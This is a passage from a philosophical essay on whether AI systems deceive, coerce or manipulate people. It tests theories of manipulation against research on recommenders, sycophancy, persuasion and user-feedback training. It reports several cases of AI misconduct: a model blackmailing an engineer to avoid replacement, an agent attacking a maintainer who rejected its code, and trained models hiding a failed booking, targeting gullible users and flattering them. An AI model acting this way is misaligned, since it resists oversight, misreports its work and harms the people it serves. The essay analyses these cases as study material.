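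The moral baseline is harder to apply here than it looks. Telling the truth about an affair is often legal, and the engineer may have no right to keep it from his colleagues. On a strict reading of Wertheimer's test, then, the model might not be threatening to leave him worse off than he is entitled to be. Defenders of moral baselines reply that threatening a legitimate act can still put undue pressure on someone if the act has nothing to do with what is being demanded. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but it is unrelated to joining a trial. The engineer's affair is just as irrelevant to whether his company should replace a piece of software.

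Fortune also describes a deliberately extreme scenario in which models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert. That would be far worse than blackmail, but it isn't coercion in Nozick's sense, because the model makes no proposal to the executive and he has no decision for it to influence.

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Their main new cases concern sabotage, fraud, false labelling and leaks. But in one additional run the coercer was a user, who was trying to blackmail a fellow board member into a vote, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro helped by finding a confidential personnel file.

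Lynch and colleagues also mention an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a code change from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which they describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. Because the agent had already done the harm, the attack was a threat under Nozick's conditions only if the agent also conveyed what would happen next, for instance that more attacks would follow unless he gave way. The maintainer could also stand by his decision and put up with the attack, so on the stricter definitions this was serious pressure. It would have become coercion only if the agent had been able to make his position unbearable.

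### Options that someone has hidden

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could coerce people without threatening them. A search engine in effect determines which options its users choose from. If it hides some results to serve its own objectives, they write, it could be said to exert "coercive power" over a user who relies on it. For example, nine flats might suit a woman who is looking for one, but the engine shows her only the flat whose owner pays a commission.

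Wood's definition supports the suggestion, since the woman believes she has only one acceptable choice. But under Carroll and colleagues' own rule, influence that a person is unaware of is manipulation, and the woman does not know that the other flats exist.

Her reasoning also differs from a coerced person's. Someone who gives in to a threat knows what she is giving up and why, but this woman thinks she has found the best flat available and might recommend the search engine to her friends. Nozick raised a related question in 1969 but left it aside. He asked whether one person coerces another into not doing something if earlier coercion has made it impossible and the other person never thinks of doing it.

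It matters whether the engine has made the eight flats unavailable to her or only hidden them. If she could find them on other websites, she still has all nine options but has a false belief about how many there are. Under Carson's rule about withholding information, this is deception if she could clearly expect a complete list. If she can find the listings only through the engine, hiding a flat has the same effect for her as taking it off the market.

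Joan McGregor's account of coercion comes closest to supporting Carroll and colleagues in that second case. McGregor looks at bargaining power instead of baselines. On her account, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one who depends on it if it can influence whether she suffers some serious harm, such as the loss of her health or security. A search engine that was the only way to find emergency housing might have that kind of power. But few searches have so much at stake, and McGregor has in mind two parties who are bargaining, whereas the woman doesn't know there is anything to bargain about.

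A better description may be that the engine has manipulated her situation. Rudinow's malingerer does the same to the psychiatrist, who has to admit him even though he hasn't fooled her. The political scientist William Riker called the political version "heresthetic" and described it as "structuring the world so you can win." His examples include redrawing electoral districts and attaching "poison pill" amendments to bills.

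Suppose 60 of a parliament's 100 members support a bill and 40 oppose it. The opponents propose a poison pill amendment that 15 of the supporters like and another 15 can't accept. The amendment passes by 55 votes to 45, but the amended bill loses the 15 supporters who can't accept it and fails by 45 votes to 55. The opponents haven't lied to or threatened anyone, and the members who changed sides had good reason to do so.

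The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether manipulating situations can be clearly separated from manipulating minds. When Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya, he changes her situation, but he seems to influence her mind at least as directly as Iago influences Othello's by leaving a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. So it helps to also ask what the target understands. The psychiatrist and the members of parliament can see what is happening to them and may be able to change the rules. The woman looking for a flat can't object to something she doesn't know about, which makes hidden pressure worse in one respect than an open threat.

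The search engine's operator can use the same power over results to coerce someone else. Suppose the operator tells a landlord that her flats will disappear from the results unless she buys advertising. She understands the proposal, but if nearly all her tenants find her through the engine, she has no reasonable way to refuse. If she refuses anyway and the operator carries out the threat, the woman looking for a flat will never see the landlord's listings.

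## Whether an AI system must intend its influence

Most definitions of deception, coercion and manipulation mention an aim or intention. When software influences someone, it is often unclear whether anyone had the required intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's content, notifications and layout, and keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the site. Suppose Maya's budgeting company runs one on its cancellation page. The algorithm tests thousands of combinations of stock pictures and phrases on real customers, and selects a crying piggy bank above the words "Was it something I did?" Most people would call this manipulation if a designer had picked the page to make customers feel guilty, but the algorithm picked it, and nobody at the company has looked at it.

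### Possible answers and their costs

If manipulation requires no intention, the page manipulates customers because of what it does to them, and they have the same complaint whether a person or a program chose the piggy bank. But accidents would then count as manipulation too. If a software fault greys out the "Cancel" button on some phones, a few customers will wrongly conclude that they can't leave, and the company will profit. It would be odd to say that the fault manipulated them.

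We could instead say that manipulation requires an intention and that software has none, so the page doesn't manipulate anyone. This keeps the connection between manipulation and blame. However, the piggy bank would then manipulate Maya if a designer chose it but not if an algorithm did, even if the pages and their effects were identical. A company could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting an algorithm choose.

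Jessica Pepp and colleagues take the middle position that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm similarly writes of "manipulation-like" influence. This fits how people talk but leaves open whether a rule against manipulation should cover the looser kind. Excluding it would still let the company escape the rule, but including it because the customer suffers the same thing either way would imply that intent was never very important.

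Another option is to call the algorithm manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to stop it from finding manipulative methods. The company was careless because it let an algorithm keep customers by any means and never checked the result, so Maya can complain about the company. But if a more careful company had checked every page and missed the problem with this one, its customers would feel the same misplaced guilt, yet by this standard nothing would have manipulated them. The designer's care seems to matter more to how much blame the company deserves than to whether the page is manipulative.

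### People who manipulate without meaning to

Requiring a deliberate plan would exclude some human manipulators too. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by aiming to get her to do what he wants while being reckless about how he does it. Baron adds that he needn't be aware of this aim.

Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who give her less attention than she thinks they should. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, and she might be hurt by the suggestion, but she is plausibly manipulating them. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. The encyclopedia adds that young children can seem manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions, and that manipulation is a habit for some adults.

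Joan seems manipulative, since her relatives would recognise the pattern at once, though someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent can deny it. But the example doesn't show that manipulation can happen without any intention. Joan wants attention, and this wish explains why she keeps sending gifts, whether or not she admits it to herself. To treat the algorithm like Joan, we would have to find something in it that plays the same role as her wish.

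### Careless influence

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2021) defines manipulation in terms of carelessness and doesn't require an intent to mislead. On this definition, someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has to do, think or feel it.

Klenk applies this test to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. They are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to increase use of the app even if the reminders showed users no reason to meditate, but not if the designers chose them because they show users such a reason. The piggy bank is manipulative by this test, because the algorithm would have kept any page that retained customers.

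But if the winning page had been an honest table of prices and features, the algorithm would have kept it for the same reason it kept the piggy bank. The table would then be manipulative too, even for customers who read it carefully and stayed because the app was good value. Klenk accepts that many ordinary sales count as manipulation on this account, and replies that manipulation in this sense isn't always wrong. The reply is consistent, but a customer who objects only to the piggy bank then needs another word for what is wrong with it.

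The account doesn't require an intention to mislead, but it does require the aim of getting someone to do something, so we still have to decide whether software can have aims.

Klenk also questions whether machines can influence people without manipulating them. Klenk wrote in 2021 that most AI systems could not even comprehend causes, let alone what counts as a reason for what. This is less convincing now that a language model can list Maya's reasons for cancelling and for staying. But a model that can state reasons may still choose its messages for their effect. If its training rewarded only keeping customers, it would have learned to give reasons or plead, depending on which worked better.

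### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues separate four things that people might have in mind when they call an AI system manipulative:

- **Incentive:** the system gets more reward in training if it changes how people behave, what they believe or what they prefer.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
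- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

An incentive to manipulate and manipulative behaviour can each occur without the other. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn how, because it had too little data or training. A system that picks words at random has no such incentive, but there is a tiny chance that it could produce a perfectly manipulative message. Language models can also pick up manipulative phrases by imitating novels and web pages, even if they aren't rewarded for using them.

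The main argument for requiring intent is that a system can meet the other three criteria by accident. During training, many systems try random actions, and one of these might be covert, harm the user and earn a high reward. Carroll and colleagues think it would be too lax to call this manipulation if the system doesn't do it consistently. The argument against requiring intent is practical, since researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

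Harm is no easier to measure, because it requires a baseline, just as threats do. If we compare a person with how she was before she used a news app, every change counts as harm, including learning the news. If we compare her with how she would have changed without the app's recommendations, we have to decide whether she would have used a chronological list of articles, a competitor's app or no app instead. Any of these might have changed her political views too.

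### When a recommender gains by changing its users

Researchers study incentives with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. A diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and the quantities the system is trained to maximise. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that fact, to one of those quantities.

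Carroll and colleagues diagram a recommender that chooses posts for a user. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the recommender shows Ana either gardening videos or anger-provoking videos on each of two evenings, and its reward is the number of minutes she watches. She starts out calm, and when calm she watches 30 minutes of gardening videos or 20 minutes of anger-provoking ones. If she watches the anger-provoking videos on the first evening, she is still angry on the second, when she will watch 60 minutes of anger-provoking videos but only 10 of gardening.

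Suppose training rewards the recommender only for the current evening. On the first evening it shows gardening, because 30 is more than 20. Ana's mood on the second evening does not affect that reward, so the recommender has no incentive to change her mood.

Now suppose training rewards the total for both evenings. Gardening videos on both evenings earn 60 minutes, but angry videos earn 20 plus 60, or 80. The recommender does best by giving up 10 minutes on the first evening to make Ana angry for the second. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the first evening's choice to her mood on the second, and another from her mood to the minutes she watches.

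The incentive disappears if the videos can't affect Ana's mood, or if she watches for just as long in any mood. The company could also hide the incentive by training the recommender on a false model in which Ana is calm on the second evening whatever it shows her. The recommender would then choose gardening videos, even though other videos could still make her angry.

Rewarding a recommender only for the current evening's viewing does not fully prevent manipulation. Some people watch angry videos for longer from the start, and a recommender can learn this without planning ahead. The company may also test several such recommenders for a month and keep the one with the most viewing. Carroll and colleagues point out that such repeated selection can favour long-term manipulation even if each system optimises only for the next click.

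An incentive to change someone also differs from an incentive to manipulate her. If the first evening's video had taught Ana to prune roses, and she watched more gardening videos afterwards because she enjoyed her new skill, the diagram would have the same arrows. We need a separate account of manipulation to explain why making her angry is worse than teaching her to prune. The diagram can be hard to draw, too, because it is often unclear where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin.

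### What Maya's assistant intends

A system doesn't necessarily act on its incentives. To tell whether it does, researchers have proposed tests for functional intent, which is intent we ascribe to a system because its behaviour adapts to bring about a result. The tests aren't meant to show whether the system is conscious.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer one such test. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a system intends an action if:

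- it performed the action;
- it could have done something else;
- according to its own model of the world and its own measure of success, no other action had a better expected result.

Suppose Maya's assistant scores 1 if she stays and 0 if she leaves. It estimates that the probability of her staying is 0.20 after a fair comparison, 0.35 after a half-price offer and 0.40 after the plea that it will be lonely without her. If it sends the plea, it meets all three conditions. If it estimated 0.45 for the half-price offer and still sent the plea, it would not meet all three, and we would need another explanation, such as a habit of imitating needy characters in fiction.

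Passing the test shows that the assistant intended to send the plea, but not that it intended Maya to feel guilty. Henry Ashton proposes that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant can observe whether Maya stays, so it can intend for her to stay. But it may be unable to observe whether she feels guilty, in which case, by Ashton's conditions, it doesn't intend her to feel guilty, even if guilt is why she stays.

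On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to move someone's emotions away from what the manipulator regards as fitting. An assistant that only tracks cancellations isn't trying to do that, so it doesn't manipulate her. On Klenk's account, the assistant manipulates her if it aims to keep her and disregards whether the plea gives her a reason to stay.

These conditions are also hard to check because testers cannot easily read a language model's estimates. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which suggests a more practical approach. A tester could simulate customers who feel no guilt towards software but respond to flattery. If the assistant switches to flattery, it is adapting to what works, but if it keeps pleading, the plea looks more like a habit.

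The result may depend on when the test is run. A model that doesn't learn between updates might keep pleading for weeks, until the next round of training replaced the plea with flattery. In that case, the company's whole process of training and retraining does the adapting, and the model alone would fail the test. The cancellation page is similar because the piggy bank stays the same while the algorithm that chose it adapts.

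### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models trained on ratings from simulated users would learn to manipulate those users. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second model gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on their behalf, and training made highly rated replies more likely. The experiment covered about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

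| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish that the user had expressed | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip, with a booking tool that fails out of the user's sight | Avoiding any mention of the error | Say that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
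| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although nobody had instructed it to manipulate or deceive. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also replied differently to two nearly identical users if one seemed gullible and the other independent.

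This targeting is evidence of functional intent, because the model's behaviour depended on who would reward it. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it quite often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this apparent evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer.

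Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data to the training, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about bookings and discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

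All the users were simulated, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. The study showed what training can produce if some people reward manipulation, so its relevance depends on whether real people reward it.

### What later work found

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the user might end up with distorted beliefs, or with judgments and actions that didn't reflect their own values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not reliably give such replies lower scores. These results suggest that training on ratings creates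 an incentive for this kind of influence. They do not suggest that Claude acted on such an incentive, since many of these users had asked it to make their decisions for them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot using real users' reactions. They built a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight in training increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, the chatbot began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

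People often end a conversation with a heart, which probably explains the affectionate goodbyes. The companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit instead discouraged people from leaving. On Klenk's account, the affectionate goodbye is manipulative because it was selected for its effect, but it doesn't seem to lead anyone to make a mistake.

In a more serious case, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI wrote that the model behaved "in ways that were not intended."

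OpenAI had tested the update, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Nobody manipulated ChatGPT's users if manipulation requires someone to intend a faulty belief or emotion, but the ignored warnings matter a great deal if a designer's lack of care is enough.

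Training for sales or votes can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, and instructed the models to stay truthful. They checked for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and these problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most rates were low. One model, Qwen, misrepresented products in 0.91% of sales pitches before training and 1.43% after one type of training. In social media posts, Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, but the other model's fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%.

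Qwen's false claims about products were probably not an attempt to sell more. After the training that produced the 1.43% rate, it beat its original version in only 50.08% of sales contests, hardly better than chance. The extra false claims brought almost no extra sales, so they look more like a side effect of training than a tactic.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that feedback is the main source of such behaviour. The study measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at each stage of training in three families of open models. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then on example answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models already had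 at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences. If so, many flattering replies are closer to a habit than a tactic. But the models in their study, unlike those in Williams and colleagues' experiment, had not been repeatedly trained on ratings from their own users. Some manipulative models in that experiment scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy as they had before that training, so such tests can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. The example answers in the training data may also come from older models that companies had trained on preferences.

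### Which concept depends most on intent

Of the three, deception depends most on intent. If an assistant has nothing like a belief and does not aim to create one in the user, its false statements are errors, however much damage they do. Even the formal definition of deception for machines requires intent.

Coercion requires a conditional threat, and intention is part of what separates a threat from a warning. Suppose the app tells Maya that it will erase her records 30 days after she cancels. The message is a warning if the company erases all old files to save storage, but a threat if it introduced the rule to stop people from leaving. Maya faces the same choice in both cases, and an investigator can work out from the message and the contract what she stands to lose. She could have as little choice if an algorithm arrived at the 30-day rule by trial and error as she would if an executive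 planned it.

Of the three, manipulation requires the least intent. Joan, for example, manipulates her relatives without a conscious plan. Klenk requires only an aim and a lack of care, and Cohen's cluster theory doesn't strictly require intention.

In practice, though, evidence of functional intent may be most useful for identifying manipulation, because manipulation may involve no false statement or penalty. Suppose the assistant tells Maya, "I'll miss you." If it says this to everyone who closes the chat window, including customers who have just renewed for a year, it has probably picked up a figure of speech. If it says this only to customers who are about to cancel, and stops when it no longer persuades them to stay, it is using the phrase as a tactic to retain them.

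## Influence that neither deceives nor coerces

A message can change what its reader thinks or does without saying anything false, creating a false belief or making a threat. An investigator who checks it against the facts and the contract will find nothing wrong, so whether it manipulates the reader depends on which account of manipulation is right. The accounts disagree about most such cases.

### A flood of true facts

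Maya's city is about to vote on charging drivers to enter the centre, and she is mildly against it. A campaign's chatbot spends ten minutes giving her accurate, relevant facts supporting the charge, about air quality, bus times and the experience of other cities, and she ends up mildly in favour. She hasn't acquired a false belief, since people who know all the facts still disagree about whether such charges are a good idea.

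*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments on conversations like this, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Moral reframing, which puts a position in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than the basic instruction to persuade. Giving the model information about the person added less than one point, whereas each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

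In a 2025 *Nature* study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported one of the leading candidates (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and the chatbots again persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that before the 2024 American election, the chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris.

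Under most accounts, the campaign's chatbot does not manipulate Maya, provided she knows who runs it. She can expect a campaign to leave out the other side, and the facts give her real reasons. Gorin might disagree, because the campaign chose these facts to win votes, and so might Klenk if the campaign would have used anything that worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding sets stricter conditions for democratic persuasion, which prohibit appealing to reasons that the persuader does not accept. Most barristers would regularly break this rule, and so would a model that argues whichever side it is given.

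If the same facts came instead from an assistant that Maya took to be neutral, she would reasonably assume that it had looked at both sides, and she would give its list more weight than a campaign's list deserves. The influence would then count as manipulation under both the covert-influence and trickery accounts, and it would be close to the deception by the assistant with a hidden sponsor.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking rated only 81% of the models' claims in the experiments as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the figure fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use information. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making so many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. So these results don't show how persuasive that many claims would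 be if all of them were accurate.

### What an accuracy requirement changes

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of accuracy more directly in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table covers the conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory. The last four models had explicit permission to invent evidence.

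| Model | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The accuracy requirement cut GPT-4o's effect by more than half. It did not significantly weaken the same model's arguments against conspiracy theories, which lowered belief by 12.9 points without the requirement and 11.0 with it.

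Falsehoods may have contributed only about a third of the effect, even though the accuracy requirement cut the average effect by more than half. In about 15% of the conversations under that requirement, the model did not argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, so belief must have risen by nearly 8 points in the other 85% to give the overall average of 4.6. Costello and colleagues estimate that when the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It made almost as many substantive claims per conversation as before (12.0 instead of 12.6), but only about a quarter as many false ones. The contribution of falsehoods would be less than a third if the instruction also made the model more cautious in tone.

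The other results also suggest that lies are not especially persuasive. In the last experiment, three models usually obeyed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories. The one that made the fewest false claims changed belief the most, though these models differ in many other ways. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth.

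The conspiracy experiments differ from Maya's case because 91% of the theories were false. A model that uses true facts to promote a false theory is still deceiving people with misleading truths. This kind of deception may also be harder to undo. After the conversations with standard GPT-4o, the model's false claims were rebutted in a second conversation, and belief fell below its starting level. If every claim had been true, there would have been no false claims to rebut, and the second conversation would have needed to supply the missing context instead.

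### Framing

A surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate creates no false belief about the odds. The patient still deliberates and is under no pressure, so this is not manipulation under either the literal version of the bypassing account or the pressure account. It is manipulation under the covert-influence account if the surgeon picks the wording for its effect. Under the trickery account, it is manipulation only if the surgeon thinks the wording will make the patient calmer than the odds justify.

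Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to use some wording. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to say one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on a packed underground train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a surgeon has to frame the odds somehow, but can avoid choosing the frame in order to get a signature.

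The reply is convincing, and it suggests that the surgeon's reason for choosing the frame matters. If the surgeon would use the survival figure even if it made patients less likely to agree, perhaps because it is kinder, the surgeon isn't using the frame to steer them. An AI system that explains treatments could be tested in the same way. If it mentions survival when the aim is to reassure patients and deaths when the aim is to put them off, it is using the frame to steer them.

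Some wordings that people call framing also leave out information. "This drug doubles your risk of a clot" is true if the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but a patient who hears only that the risk doubles may think it is large. If so, she has a false belief, and the case belongs with misleading truths.

### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, whether by agreeing with them or by excessively flattering or validating them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, distinguish agreement with a person's claims from social sycophancy, which affirms the person's actions or self-image. For example, a user might write, "I think I did something wrong," and the model might answer that what they did makes sense. This contradicts the user's statement but tells them what they hoped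 to hear. It may not be false, because whether someone behaved well is often a matter of judgment.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people do. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

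The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and thought its answers were better. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view.

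That last finding matters for the trickery account, because misplaced attention is a faulty mental state even if everything the model says is true. The covert-influence account counts the flattery as manipulation only if the user takes it for an honest opinion, as these participants apparently did, and the pressure account does not count it at all. These verdicts change if the praise is deserved, because telling people they were right gives them evidence when they were right and the model would have told them otherwise if they weren't. The verdicts may also change if the user asked for comfort and knows that the praise is meant as comfort.

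Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two." Participants guessed a rule, saw another sequence from an AI, and guessed again, for three rounds.

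In a simplified example with invented numbers, 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. A participant thinks the rules equally likely and guesses the narrow one. The AI then shows her 8-10-12. She assumes it picked this sequence at random from those the real rule allows, which would give it a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one. On that assumption, she should become 91% confident in the narrow rule, and a second example of the same kind should take her to 99%. Her only mistake is the assumption. The AI picked the examples because they fitted her guess, so they are no evidence for it.

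People also don't get closer to the truth on average. Suppose half of a group guess the narrow rule and see one example that fits it, which makes them 91% confident in it. The other half guess the broad rule and see a sequence that fits their guess. The sequence they see rules out the narrow rule for nine in ten of them, but for the rest it fits both rules and leaves them 91% confident in the narrow one. Nearly everyone is now more confident about which rule is right, but the group's average confidence in the narrow rule is still 50%, as it was at the start.

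In the experiment, 29.5% of participants found the rule when the AI showed them random even numbers. Only 8.4% did when it chose examples to fit their guess, and 5.9% did with ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about choosing examples. People in the last two groups became more confident. When the AI chose examples to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, but the difference from the group shown examples that fit their guess could be due to chance.

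In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Ask Don't Tell* that the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic models are. The title suggests that asking questions rather than making statements may reduce sycophancy.

### Emotional attachment

People can become fond of a chatbot while knowing that it is software. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the models were, meaning how much they encouraged users to treat them as a social partner, for instance by mirroring users' emotions. Over the month, people wanted more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but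 brought no long-term psychological or social benefit.

The trickery account is hard to apply here because there is no settled view of how fond of a chatbot a person should be. Barnhill's version works better because its test is whether the influence usually goes against the person's interests. A month of conversations that people enjoy less and less, without lasting benefit, might meet that condition, especially if the conversations took time away from friends. Under Noggle's 2025 theory, the question is whether people kept going back against their own judgment. The growing gap between wanting and enjoying makes it plausible that they did, but people can also want something they don't much enjoy and think it worthwhile, as many joggers do.

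To settle the matter, it would also help to know whether the company adjusted the chatbot's warmth to increase use without asking whether the warmth did users any good. On Klenk's account, that would be enough for manipulation. It also matters whether and how the company uses the attachment. A companion that never uses it to get anything has at most made the user easier to influence. If the companion pleads with her when she says goodbye, as some companion apps do, it is exploiting a weakness it helped to create. Gausen notes that a system can also use the rapport it has built to persuade someone more effectively.

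### Words suggested by a writing tool

A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence their views without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that these people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and their answers to a later survey about their own opinions leaned the same way.

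*Reactive Writers* (2026) looks at how a writing assistant might influence people without deceiving or coercing them. The writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant offered ideas from only one side. Someone with mixed feelings about social media can sincerely agree with ten suggestions in its favour and never get round to her own doubts. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its findings concern assistants with a strong slant, so they may not apply to ordinary predictive text.

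Of all the cases here, this one fits the covert-influence account best. Nobody lies to the writer or pressures her, and she approves every sentence, but she doesn't know that the suggestions favor one side. The case also fits Carroll and colleagues' rule. It can fit the trickery account because the writer pays too much attention to one side, but only if somebody intended this. A slant that came from the training data without anyone choosing or noticing it would be an unintended bias.

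A label would change the verdict on the covert-influence account. If the tool were labelled "suggestions favour social media" and had a switch for the opposite setting, the writer would know which way it leaned, as someone reading a campaign leaflet does. The label might not stop the tool from affecting her opinions, so whether it manipulates her would still be an open question on the other accounts.

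### Influence that people ask for

Daniel wants to give up smoking and asks a chatbot to coach him and be hard on him. The chatbot has him plan what he will do when he wants a cigarette after dinner. It gets him to promise one day without smoking, then three. It asks how he will feel in ten years if he doesn't stop, and it shows him photographs of diseased lungs. He already knows the medical facts, so hardly any of this is new information to him.

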